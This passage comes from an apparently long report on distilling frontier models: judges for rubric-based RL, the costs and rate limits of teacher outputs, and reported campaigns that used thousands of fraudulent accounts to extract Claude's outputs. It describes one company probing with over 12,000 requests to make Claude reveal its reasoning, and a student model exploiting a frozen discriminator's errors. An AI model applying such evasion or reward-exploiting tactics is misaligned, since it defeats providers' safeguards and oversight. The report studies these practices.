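
The student scored higher with live rubrics than with rubrics written once. With GPT-5.2-chat as the grader, it scored 65.0% with rubrics that followed its current mistakes, and 61.4% with rubrics that GPT-5.2-chat had written from its own answers before training began. When GPT-5.2-chat gave each answer only an overall score, the student reached 62.5%. So 136,000 plain grading calls produced most of the gain, and the other 85,000 calls added 2.5 points.

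| Run | Judge | Steps | Prompts per step | Answers per prompt | Answers graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 300 | 96 | 16 | 460,800 |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-5.2-chat | 531 | 32 | 8 | 135,936 |
| Zhang and colleagues, general requests | Qwen3-235B | 60 | 128 | 8 | 61,440 |
| Zhang and colleagues, shopping | Qwen3-235B | 400 | 8 | 32 | 102,400 |

These runs are 4 to 33 times smaller than the example of 2,048,000 answers, but they trained small students on narrow sets of prompts. Even at this size, Zhang and colleagues had to limit the number of calls. They had 18 general criteria for their shopping assistant, such as not recommending products that don't exist, but used only five in their main experiments because each one needed a separate call for every answer. The other 13 would have added 1.3 million calls.

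### Does the judge have to be a frontier model?

The available experiments suggest that reinforcement learning usually doesn't need a frontier model as its judge, at least when the judge has a good rubric. Zhang and colleagues trained the same student with three different judges and kept everything else the same. PLawBench tests legal reasoning in Chinese.

| Judge during training | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
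|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The student trained with the smallest judge did about as well as the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged the final tests, which should, if anything, have favored the student trained on its grades.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by whether the criterion states the knowledge needed to judge an answer. For example, a criterion might require an answer to attribute the expansion of freezing water to hydrogen bonding, which a small model can check by reading. If the criterion requires only a "scientifically accurate" explanation, the judge has to know the science. When they compared four judges with a fifth, agreement was higher on criteria that stated the knowledge (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0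 is chance) than on criteria that didn't (0.61), although they had only 59 of the latter.

The results from Gunjal and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained students with judges of different sizes, with and without rubrics:

| Judge during training | Student's score with rubrics (%) | Without rubrics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0 | 24.9 |
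| Qwen 7B | 26.7 | 22.0 |

A 7-billion-parameter judge with a rubric produced a better student than GPT-4o-mini without one. When all the judges had rubrics, GPT-4o-mini was still the best by 1.2 points.

Even smaller judges can work. *EvoLM* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter student with judges of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the 1.7-billion-parameter judge produced the best student. That student averaged 69.3%, compared with 66.5 to 69.0% for those trained with larger judges, even though the larger judges were much more accurate on a separate test of judging. The paper suggests that larger judges may be too forgiving of vague criteria. The student was also learning to write the rubrics, so it benefited from a strict judge that forced it to write precise ones.

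*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a judge of the same small size to answer yes or no for each criterion, and the judge scored 0.902 on a controlled benchmark. On a harder set of scientific criteria, the best method was to read the verdict from the model's internal activations instead of its written answer. Developers can do that only with a model they run on their own hardware.

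A stronger judge seemed to help in the study by Hong and colleagues. Replacing GPT-5.2-chat with Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered the student's average over the four contests from 49.3% to 45.9%. But the replacement also wrote the teacher answers and the rubrics, so the drop doesn't come from grading alone.

The frontier model may be more useful for writing rubrics than for applying them. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics that different models wrote without reference answers. Student models trained on GPT-4o's rubrics scored 34.2%, while those trained on rubrics from three open-weight Qwen models scored 31.1% to 32.7%. Giving o3-mini a reference answer improved its rubrics more than switching models did, raising the student model's score from 32.4% to 35.9%. Writing those rubrics takes a few thousand calls, all before training.

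None of this shows that a small judge would be good enough for a long proof or a large software project, where even checking one criterion can be difficult. Most of the students were also small, and a student close to the frontier could make mistakes that only a frontier model would detect.

### What a blocked account does to a run

If the provider blocks the account at step 200 of 500, the developer can save the student model and resume training later. But the training hardware sits idle in the meantime, and earlier grades can't replace the missing ones, because each step needs grades for the student's latest answers.

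Switching to another judge keeps the training run going but changes the reward. Zhang and colleagues compared five judges' decisions with people's on 100 cases of whether an answer met a criterion. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 answers and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly passed 1 and wrongly failed 18. If a run switched from Claude to DeepSeek, the student would get credit for answers that had failed before.

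GRPO would cancel part of that change, because the advantages stay the same if the new judge scores every answer in a group higher by the same amount. But a lenient judge may pass all the answers in a group, and then the student learns nothing from them. If the interruption comes in the middle of a group, the answers that the lenient judge graded will look better than the rest regardless of their quality. Judges also differ in which answers they score highly. As a training judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave higher rewards to longer answers, and more of its student's outputs ran into the length limit.

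Researchers can lose access to a model they use as a judge even without a ban. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues had used to grade their tests, so they had to grade later experiments with its successor. The new scores were not comparable with the old ones.

Since students trained with different judges ended up about equally good, a developer who has a tested replacement ready might lose little by switching. But each run in those experiments used the same judge throughout, so they don't show the effect of switching mid-run. Another precaution is to train a local reward model on the frontier model's early grades.

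### Why feedback on every token is harder to get

A grade tells the student how good a whole answer is, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long. On-policy distillation gives it feedback on each token. The student writes an answer y to a prompt x, and the teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. With π for the student's probabilities and p for the teacher's, the reward for token t is

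log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) − log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

The reward is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. Because the student wrote the text, it also gets feedback on what to do after its own mistakes, which wouldn't appear in a teacher's example answers.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models post-trained with on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports that the method matched RL's results on reasoning tests with a fraction of the compute. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that the student model reached 70% on the 2024 AIME with 1,800 processor-hours, compared with 17,920 for RL.

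An outsider usually can't do this with a frontier model, because the formula needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. A user on OpenAI's developer forum explains in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the interface supports probabilities only with reasoning turned off. Even then, it gives them only for text that the OpenAI model generates. To score a student's answer, a developer would have to send the text up to each token and ask for the next one. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take 1,000 requests, so the 2,048,000 answers in the example above would take about 2 billion. Many of those requests would still not return the probability of the student's token, because such interfaces give probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens.

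*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* describes a way to train a student model using only the teacher's text. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, the student came close to matching it on chat prompts. The researchers collected 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat once. They then trained a second local model, the discriminator, in the same way as a reward model, to score GPT-5-Chat's answer to a prompt above the student's. The student's reward is the score the discriminator gives its answer, so the student learns to write answers that the discriminator can't distinguish from GPT-5-Chat's. As the student improves, the researchers keep training the discriminator on the student's new answers. Training lasted about 2,400 steps and required no further calls to GPT-5-Chat.

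The preference data needs no separate labeling, because the teacher's answer always counts as the better one. The discriminator had to be updated during training, because when the researchers froze it, the student began to exploit its errors after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

A 14-billion-parameter student trained with this method scored 52.1 on the main chat test, compared with 50.6 after SFT on the same answers and 50.0 before training. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. On other instructions, SFT lowered the student's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while training with the discriminator raised it to 50.4. The differences are small, but the method beat SFT for all five students on all four tests.

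This method may work much less well for difficult reasoning. When Hong and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B on mathematics, the student's AIME score rose only from 24.2% to 27.5%, while training with live grades from the same teacher raised it to 62.5%. They suspect that the student's answers were so different from the teacher's that the discriminator could always tell them apart, so its scores carried little information about which of the student's answers were better.

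Hong and colleagues also found that access to the teacher's probabilities may not help much. With the same open-weight teacher, text-only rubrics and grades beat token-by-token feedback by 13 points on average. To see why, they scored a fixed set of student answers both ways. A correct answer got a higher rubric score than an incorrect one about 90% of the time, but the teacher assigned it a higher probability only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The teacher seems to have assigned higher probabilities to fluent text in its own style than to correct solutions in another. The comparison covers one small student and one teacher on contest mathematics, and other studies have reported better results for token-by-token feedback. But if the finding holds more widely, a provider that withholds probabilities but sells grades is still supplying the more valuable kind of feedback.

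## What would each use cost, and how long would it take under a rate limit?

At the prices and rate limits of late 2026, most of these uses would cost less than $50,000 and take less than a day on one account. The exception is a set of 800,000 reasoning traces, which would cost about $320,000 and take a week.

### Prices and limits in late 2026

The estimates below use Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work, and Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model. The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* as of November 25, 2026, and the rate limits from its *Rate limits* as of December 1.

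| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $8 | $0.10 |
| Output, per million tokens | $40 | $0.50 |
| Input read from cache, per million tokens | $0.20 | $0.01 |
| Batch input / output, per million tokens | $4 / $20 | $0.05 / $0.25 |
| Requests per minute | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| New input tokens per minute | 4 million | 10 million |
| Output tokens per minute | 800,000 | 2 million |

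Batch processing halves the price for customers who submit many requests together and wait for the results. Agents rely on caching for a discount on repeated input. With Fable 5.2, storing text for five minutes costs $10 per million tokens, and each later read costs a fortieth of the normal input price. Cached input also doesn't count toward the input token limit.

These limits are for Scale, Anthropic's highest standard tier. Start, the lowest of the three standard tiers, allows 100,000 output tokens per minute from Fable 5.2, an eighth of the Scale limit. New customers may begin below that, and large ones can negotiate higher limits. The limits apply to a whole organization, so adding users to the same account doesn't raise them.

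OpenAI charges similar prices. Its *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for that model, which now has a successor. In late September, OpenAI charged the same for its cheap GPT-6 Luna as Anthropic does for Haiku 5.5.

### Assumptions

| Use | Calls per kept output | Input tokens per call | Output tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | 1 | 500 | 10,000 |
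| Agent trajectories | 125 | 690 new, 21,400 cached | 220 |
| Preference labels | 2 | 1,500 | 100 |
| Tasks with tests | 1.43 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Live grades | 1 | 1,500 | 50 |

The estimate for traces assumes that the developer keeps every trace, since checking the answers made little difference in the OpenThoughts experiments. It also assumes that the interface returns the full trace, which many interfaces no longer do.

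For trajectories, each attempt takes 35 exchanges and 28% of attempts succeed, as in SWE-smith. The token counts come from the SERA project's estimate for the same data. A newer teacher would succeed more often on those tasks, but developers would probably give it longer ones.

For preference labels, cheaper models write each pair of answers, and the frontier model judges the pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. For tasks, each call produces a problem and about 20 tests, and the developer keeps 70% of the tasks, about the same share as in ACECODER. For live grading, the model checks all the criteria in one call and gives a short verdict without reasoning first. The lengths for labels, tasks and grades are round guesses.

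### The estimates

The times assume that the developer sends ordinary requests to Fable 5.2 at the full Scale rate, day and night.

| Use | Total calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2, batch | Haiku 5.5 | Days at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 traces | 1,000 | 500,000 | 10 million | $404 | $202 | $5 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 traces | 100,000 | 50 million | 1 billion | $40,400 | $20,200 | $505 | 0.9 |
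| 800,000 traces | 800,000 | 400 million | 8 billion | $323,200 | $161,600 | $4,040 | 6.9 |
| 5,000 agent trajectories | 625,000 | 13.8 billion (97% cached) | 138 million | $12,500 | Not practical | $256 | 0.12 |
| 60,000 preference labels | 120,000 | 180 million | 12 million | $1,920 | $960 | $24 | 0.03 |
| 20,000 tasks with tests | 28,600 | 29 million | 86 million | $3,660 | $1,830 | $46 | 0.07 |
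| 2,048,000 live grades | 2,048,000 | 3.1 billion | 102 million | $28,700 | Not practical | $358 | 0.5 |

The number of calls is a poor guide to cost. Live grading takes more than twice as many calls as collecting 800,000 traces but costs less than a tenth as much, because each grade is short.

The cost of traces depends heavily on the acceptance rate. At these prices and lengths, generating all 59,029 traces that s1 filtered down to 1,000 would cost about $23,800 before any grading, compared with $404 for the final 1,000 alone.

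Caching matters most for trajectories. Without it, 5,000 trajectories would cost about $116,000 instead of $12,500, and would take 2.4 days under the input limit instead of about 3 hours.

Batch processing is a poor fit for agent trajectories because an agent needs the result of each step before it can take the next. Anthropic stores cached text for at most an hour, so slow batches would also lose the cached price, and the trajectories would then cost about $58,000 even at half price. Delays are also a problem for live grading. OpenAI takes 30% off GPT-6.2 Astra requests if it can take up to two hours to complete them. If each of the 500 steps in a training run waited the full two hours for its grades, the delays would add up to 42 days.

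### Which limit determines the time

A provider that limits requests, input and output separately makes the developer wait for whichever takes longest:

time = max(calls ÷ requests per minute, new input ÷ input limit, output ÷ output limit)

For 800,000 traces from Fable 5.2, the three times are:

- requests: 800,000 ÷ 13,000 = 62 minutes
- input: 400 million ÷ 4 million = 100 minutes
- output: 8 billion ÷ 800,000 = 10,000 minutes, or 6.9 days

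Only the output limit determines how long this developer needs, so Anthropic could cut the request limit to a hundredth of its present level without causing much delay.

For 2,048,000 live grades, they are:

- requests: 2,048,000 ÷ 13,000 = 158 minutes
- input: 3.07 billion ÷ 4 million = 768 minutes, or 12.8 hours
- output: 102 million ÷ 800,000 = 128 minutes

The judge has to read the whole answer before grading it, so calls can reach a token limit before the request limit even when the verdicts are short. With Fable 5.2, calls reach the request limit first only if each has fewer than about 308 new input tokens and 62 output tokens. The 768 minutes add about a minute and a half to each of the 500 steps.

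The result is different at OpenAI, which counts input and output tokens toward one limit. On the highest tier for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI allows 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens per minute, so the token limit is reached first only if requests average more than 2,667 tokens. A live grade uses 1,550 tokens, so the request limit is reached first, and all 2,048,000 grades take 2.3 hours. The 800,000 traces would take 3.5 hours, compared with a week at Anthropic. An organization gets these limits automatically after buying $500 of credit (Cable, 2026, *OpenAI API Rate Limits*).

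Actual runs would be slower than these figures. Anthropic also limits how quickly a customer's usage can grow from one minute to the next, which would delay the start of a large job and could interrupt live grading, where thousands of requests arrive together after each training step. Generating the trajectories would require many agents working at once.

Batch requests have separate limits. On the Scale tier, Anthropic allows 500,000 queued requests, so a developer could submit 800,000 prompts in two rounds. On its highest tier, OpenAI allows up to 15 billion queued tokens for GPT-6 Astra, counting only input tokens. The prompts for 800,000 traces contain 0.4 billion tokens, so the whole job would fit in the queue at once.

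### If the outputs are three times as long

Tripling the length of the prompts and traces triples the cost and the time. The 800,000 traces would then cost about $970,000 and take 21 days under Anthropic's rate limit.

Live grades would cost $86,000 and take 1.6 days. At OpenAI, each grade would have 4,650 tokens, so the job would now reach the token limit before the request limit and take 4 hours. If the judge reasoned for 1,000 tokens before each verdict, with the original lengths otherwise unchanged, Fable 5.2 would take 1.9 days and cost about $111,000, and the output limit would determine the time.

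If a trajectory has three times as many steps, its repeated input grows ninefold. Caching lowers the price of that input, so the total cost rises only from $12,500 to about $53,000, provided the teacher succeeds just as often. The time only triples, to about 9 hours, because cached input doesn't count toward the rate limit.

### The monthly spending cap

Anthropic also limits how much a customer can spend each month to $500 on the Start tier, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale. A customer who reaches the limit has to wait until the next month or ask for a higher limit.

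The spending cap restricts large jobs much more than the rate limits do. A Scale customer who generates 800,000 output tokens per minute with Fable 5.2 spends $46,000 a day on output alone and reaches the cap in a little over four days. The rate limit would allow about 35 billion output tokens in a 30-day month, but the cap allows at most 5 billion at the list price, or 10 billion with batch processing.

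At the list price, a developer collecting 800,000 traces would therefore reach the monthly cap after collecting about 60% of them. With batch processing, the whole set would fit within one month's cap. On the Start tier, the cap covers 1,000 traces from Fable 5.2 but none of the other uses in the table. Collecting 800,000 traces on that tier would take 54 years at the list price, although Anthropic moves customers to higher tiers as their usage grows.

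### Compared with the cost of training

For a small project, the teacher's outputs can cost far more than training the student. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that renting a processor costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At that price, the 7 processor-hours needed to train s1 would cost $10 to $21. The 1,000 traces from Fable 5.2 would cost 20 to 40 times as much.

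Live grading is closer in cost to the training it supports. The RL run that McKay compared with on-policy distillation took 17,920 processor-hours, or about $27,000 to $54,000 at the same rental prices. Paying $28,700 for Fable 5.2's grades would raise that cost by roughly 50% to 100%. Haiku 5.5's grades would cost $358, or about 1% of the cost of the run.

These sums are small for an AI company. Buying everything in the table once would cost about $411,000. Denain and Wu report that the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development in the year to September 2025, so the purchase would have cost 0.3% of that. Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Both companies spent most of this money on experiments and other work outside the final training runs of released models. A company that distills would also need to experiment with its data, but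 buying everything in the table ten times would still cost only about 3% of MiniMax's budget.

Frontier developers spend far more. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on all its computing in 2026. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends $411,000 every five to six minutes.

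### How falling prices loosen a limit set in money

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They calculated the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question.

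The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition lowers the price. They also warn that benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of what AI costs in practice. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used a different dataset and found that prices fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year.

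If traces as useful as Fable 5.2's became 13 times cheaper each year, the price of 800,000 would drop from $323,200 to about $25,000 after one year and $1,900 after two. If they became 5 times cheaper each year, it would drop to about $65,000 and then $13,000. Under a fixed spending cap of $200,000 a month, a customer can buy about 495,000 such traces a month at today's list price. After one year of the 13-fold decline, the customer could buy about 6.4 million a month. To hold the monthly number of traces constant at that rate, the provider would have to divide the cap by 13 every year.

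The newest models don't get cheaper nearly as fast. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price 20% below Fable 5.1's. A fixed cap therefore still limits how much text a customer can buy from the best model, but it becomes much looser for a customer satisfied with last year's level of ability.

Token limits can loosen too, because providers raise them. *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* (Willison, September 2025) lists the limits on Anthropic's highest standard tier as 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute. Fable 5.2's limits are now twice as high, and those for Anthropic's other current models are five times as high.

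### Why a subscription can cost less per token

Companies also sell access to their best models for a fixed monthly fee. Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's $100 and $200 plans include GPT-6 Astra, with a cap on messages. At the metered price of $50 per million output tokens, $200 buys 4 million tokens, or 400 traces of 10,000 tokens each, ignoring input. A subscriber on the $200 plan who gets more than about 13 such traces a day pays less per token than a metered customer.

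A company can afford this because most subscribers use much less than the plan allows. Suppose nine subscribers each generate 1 million output tokens a month and a tenth generates 31 million. The average is 4 million, and at that average the company collects as much as it would by charging all ten the metered price. But the heavy user pays only about $6.45 per million tokens.

A message cap also favors anyone collecting long outputs, since a reasoning trace may count the same as a one-line reply. Metered customers pay for every token, but they can send thousands of requests per minute from their own software. A subscription is designed for one person typing, so a single plan would be far too slow for most of the uses in the table, and anyone who wanted the lower price at a large scale would need many accounts.

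## How many exchanges have known extraction campaigns used?

The extraction campaigns AI developers have disclosed used from about 100,000 to more than 151 million exchanges. Most of the counts come from Anthropic, which accuses Chinese companies of covertly collecting Claude's outputs to train their own models. The larger campaigns used far more exchanges than a student model needs for its first big gains. But many exchanges were single steps in an agent's work or requests to clean up text the accused company already had, and some were answers to that company's own customers.

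### The reported volumes

Anthropic published counts in February and September 2026 and sent another to two US senators in June. All of them are minimums.

| Reported | Company | Exchanges | Period | Average per day | Purpose, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not given | | Reasoning, grading, replies on sensitive topics |
| February | Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not given | | Agent work, coding, data analysis, vision |
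| February | MiniMax | 13 million | Not given | | Agentic coding, tool use |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5 | 640,000 | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | Reasoning traces for agent work, coding and other long tasks |
| September | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | Reasoning traces, partly from customers' requests |
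| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 864,000 | Reasoning traces, partly from customers' requests |
| September | Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Extracting and cleaning traces, grading, writing tasks |
| September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Data for SFT and RL from its users' sessions |

In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. DeepSeek's requests included asking Claude to grade answers against rubrics, so Claude acted as the reward model for RL. DeepSeek also collected inoffensive replies to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Anthropic doesn't say how many of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges went to each use.

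The June count comes from a letter to the leading members of the Senate Banking Committee. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters story, puts the number of accounts at almost 25,000. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic attributed the campaign to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory.

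Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the September counts. The two counts for Alibaba both cover May 1 to June 5, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter fell in that period, at least 122 million more came in the next 56 days, or about 2.2 million a day. This assumes Anthropic didn't later discover more exchanges from the spring.

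DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July are about 80 times its February total. Its use of Claude may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have become better at recognizing it.

Other developers have published less. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Google described one attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Just Security, a similar publication, reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs.

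### The US advisory and the Chinese response

In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China) have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

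The agencies also list the models each company copied from. They say DeepSeek used 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of the 12 came out after DeepSeek had released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Outputs from those later models, which include Claude 3.7 (February 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025), can't have helped train either one.

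DeepSeek later released updated versions of both models, and the agencies may mean those. But the list also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until September 2025, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek may still have distilled US models, but these errors make the advisory a poor guide to which outputs trained which model.

The advisory and Anthropic's report also differ on Moonshot. The agencies say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic says Moonshot mostly used Claude Opus, a less capable line of models, and mentions only Zhipu as having tried to extract data from Fable.

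The agencies call DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Including that cost may not raise the figure much, since even 800,000 traces at Fable 5.2's current list price would add only about 6%.

China's government rejects the accusations. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urging the US not to make "unfounded accusations or smears". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique. The ministry added that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

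The ministry had made a similar argument after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from Georgetown University's CSET, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. The second argument defends the practice but does not address whether Anthropic's counts are right.

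The companies have said little to reporters. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. In September, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried.

Chen and Zhang (2026) also got no reply from Alibaba for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, their article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic also accused, in September. Tian calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder", meaning that US companies use this route themselves and want to stop others from catching up by it.

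Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind its counts. It says it is highly confident in its attributions, which it bases on evidence such as IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Deciding which exchanges belong to a campaign still takes judgement, especially when several companies share accounts.

### Exchanges per account

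The campaigns spread their exchanges over so many accounts that the average account did very little.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
| Zhipu, traces sent for cleaning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
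| Moonshot, customers' requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |

In the SWE-smith project, an agent took about 35 exchanges to make one attempt at fixing a bug. An average account in Alibaba's spring campaign made fewer exchanges than that in a day. Even 860 exchanges a day is only one every 100 seconds.

The figure for Zhipu could be too low. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to the company over the same ten days. If the 273 accounts made all of them, each averaged about 1,100 a day.

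These averages are calculated as if every account was active throughout the campaign, but Anthropic bans accounts as it finds them and the companies replace them. If each of Alibaba's 25,000 accounts lasted a week, only about 3,900 would have been active at a time, averaging 165 exchanges a day each. Use could also have varied between accounts. If all 25,000 were active throughout but a tenth of them made 90% of the exchanges, that tenth would have averaged 230 a day and the rest fewer than 3.

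Some accounts also served more than one company. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts that Alibaba used. In February, it described a reseller that had more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. An account with few exchanges for one company may therefore have had many for other customers.

### Why so many exchanges?

Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains in agent work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It doesn't name the study or give a number, so the claim doesn't show how many exchanges would be enough. But it is consistent with the published experiments, in which the first thousand reasoning traces or the first few hundred trajectories brought the steepest gains.

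Agent work explains much of the difference. The cost estimates above assume 125 exchanges per successful trajectory. At that rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would produce about 104,000 trajectories, roughly the size of the OpenThoughts-Agent dataset, and Moonshot's 3.4 million in the February report would produce about 27,000. Academic groups have published similarly large datasets. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would produce about 1.2 million trajectories, which is much harder to explain as agent work.

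Companies also use frontier models to process text they already have. Anthropic attributed 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, most of them for cleaning extracted reasoning traces. It counted 770,609 exchanges passing through a program that Zhipu used for this cleaning. If each of those held one trace, Zhipu processed almost as many traces as the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's set and used about four exchanges on each. Zhipu also had Claude score and filter training data, and write tasks with solutions and tests.

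Xiaomi used Claude in a similar way. It started with recorded sessions between its own MiMo models and their users, and had Claude reconstruct the programming environments the users had been working in. Claude also turned long conversations into cleaner examples, wrote both sides of new conversations, and judged answers. One finished example could therefore take several exchanges.

In some of these exchanges, Claude helped prepare training data that came from other models. For one project, Zhipu collected answers to cybersecurity challenges from another US company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them. Anthropic's counts include the grading but not the answers, so they may leave out much of the data that the grading helped select.

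Covering more kinds of work also adds to the total. Anthropic says Alibaba collected Claude's outputs on several kinds of work and used them for three successive versions of Qwen. Alibaba's staff also used Claude to develop RL environments, build internal software and study model architectures. It isn't clear how much of this ordinary research work is in the 151 million.

New frontier models give companies a reason to collect data again. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The counts from the experiments above each cover one dataset from a fixed teacher, but a company that releases a model every few months may rebuild its data each time.

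Failed requests also count toward the total. One company made more than 12,000 requests to test which ones would get Claude to reveal its reasoning, and Anthropic says it rejected the vast majority. That number is tiny compared with millions of exchanges, but ordinary failures, like those in SWE-smith, are much more common.

Anthropic says that Moonshot also passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, returned Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of these exchanges for training. That is about 30,000 exchanges a day, or about 12% of Moonshot's average daily volume from May to July. Customer requests may make up a larger share overall, because Anthropic presents the ten days as one instance.

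According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did the same with some requests from people who used DeepSeek's models through coding tools. The number of exchanges then depends on how much work customers want done, not on how much data the company needs. The requests also contained private material, such as company documents and working passwords, that the customers had not knowingly sent to Anthropic.

Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, suggests another reason for high volumes. Export controls limit how many advanced processors Chinese companies can buy, and some of them have more money than they can spend on computing for research. Paying for a US model's outputs gives them the use of processors they can't buy. Such a company may use Claude even for work its own models could do, to keep its own processors free.

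### Transcripts that companies buy

The counts also miss some of the data. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Intermediaries, such as apps that pass users' requests to Claude, had recorded the conversations and sold them to the vendors.

Someone who buys transcripts of Claude's exchanges doesn't need to send Claude any requests. Vicuna was similarly trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. But many of the people whose exchanges are now for sale don't know that anyone recorded them.

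Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running its own reselling service through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect customers' exchanges for training. That is plausible, but Anthropic's evidence is indirect, and the service could simply be making money by selling access that people in China can't buy directly.

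### How much text is that?

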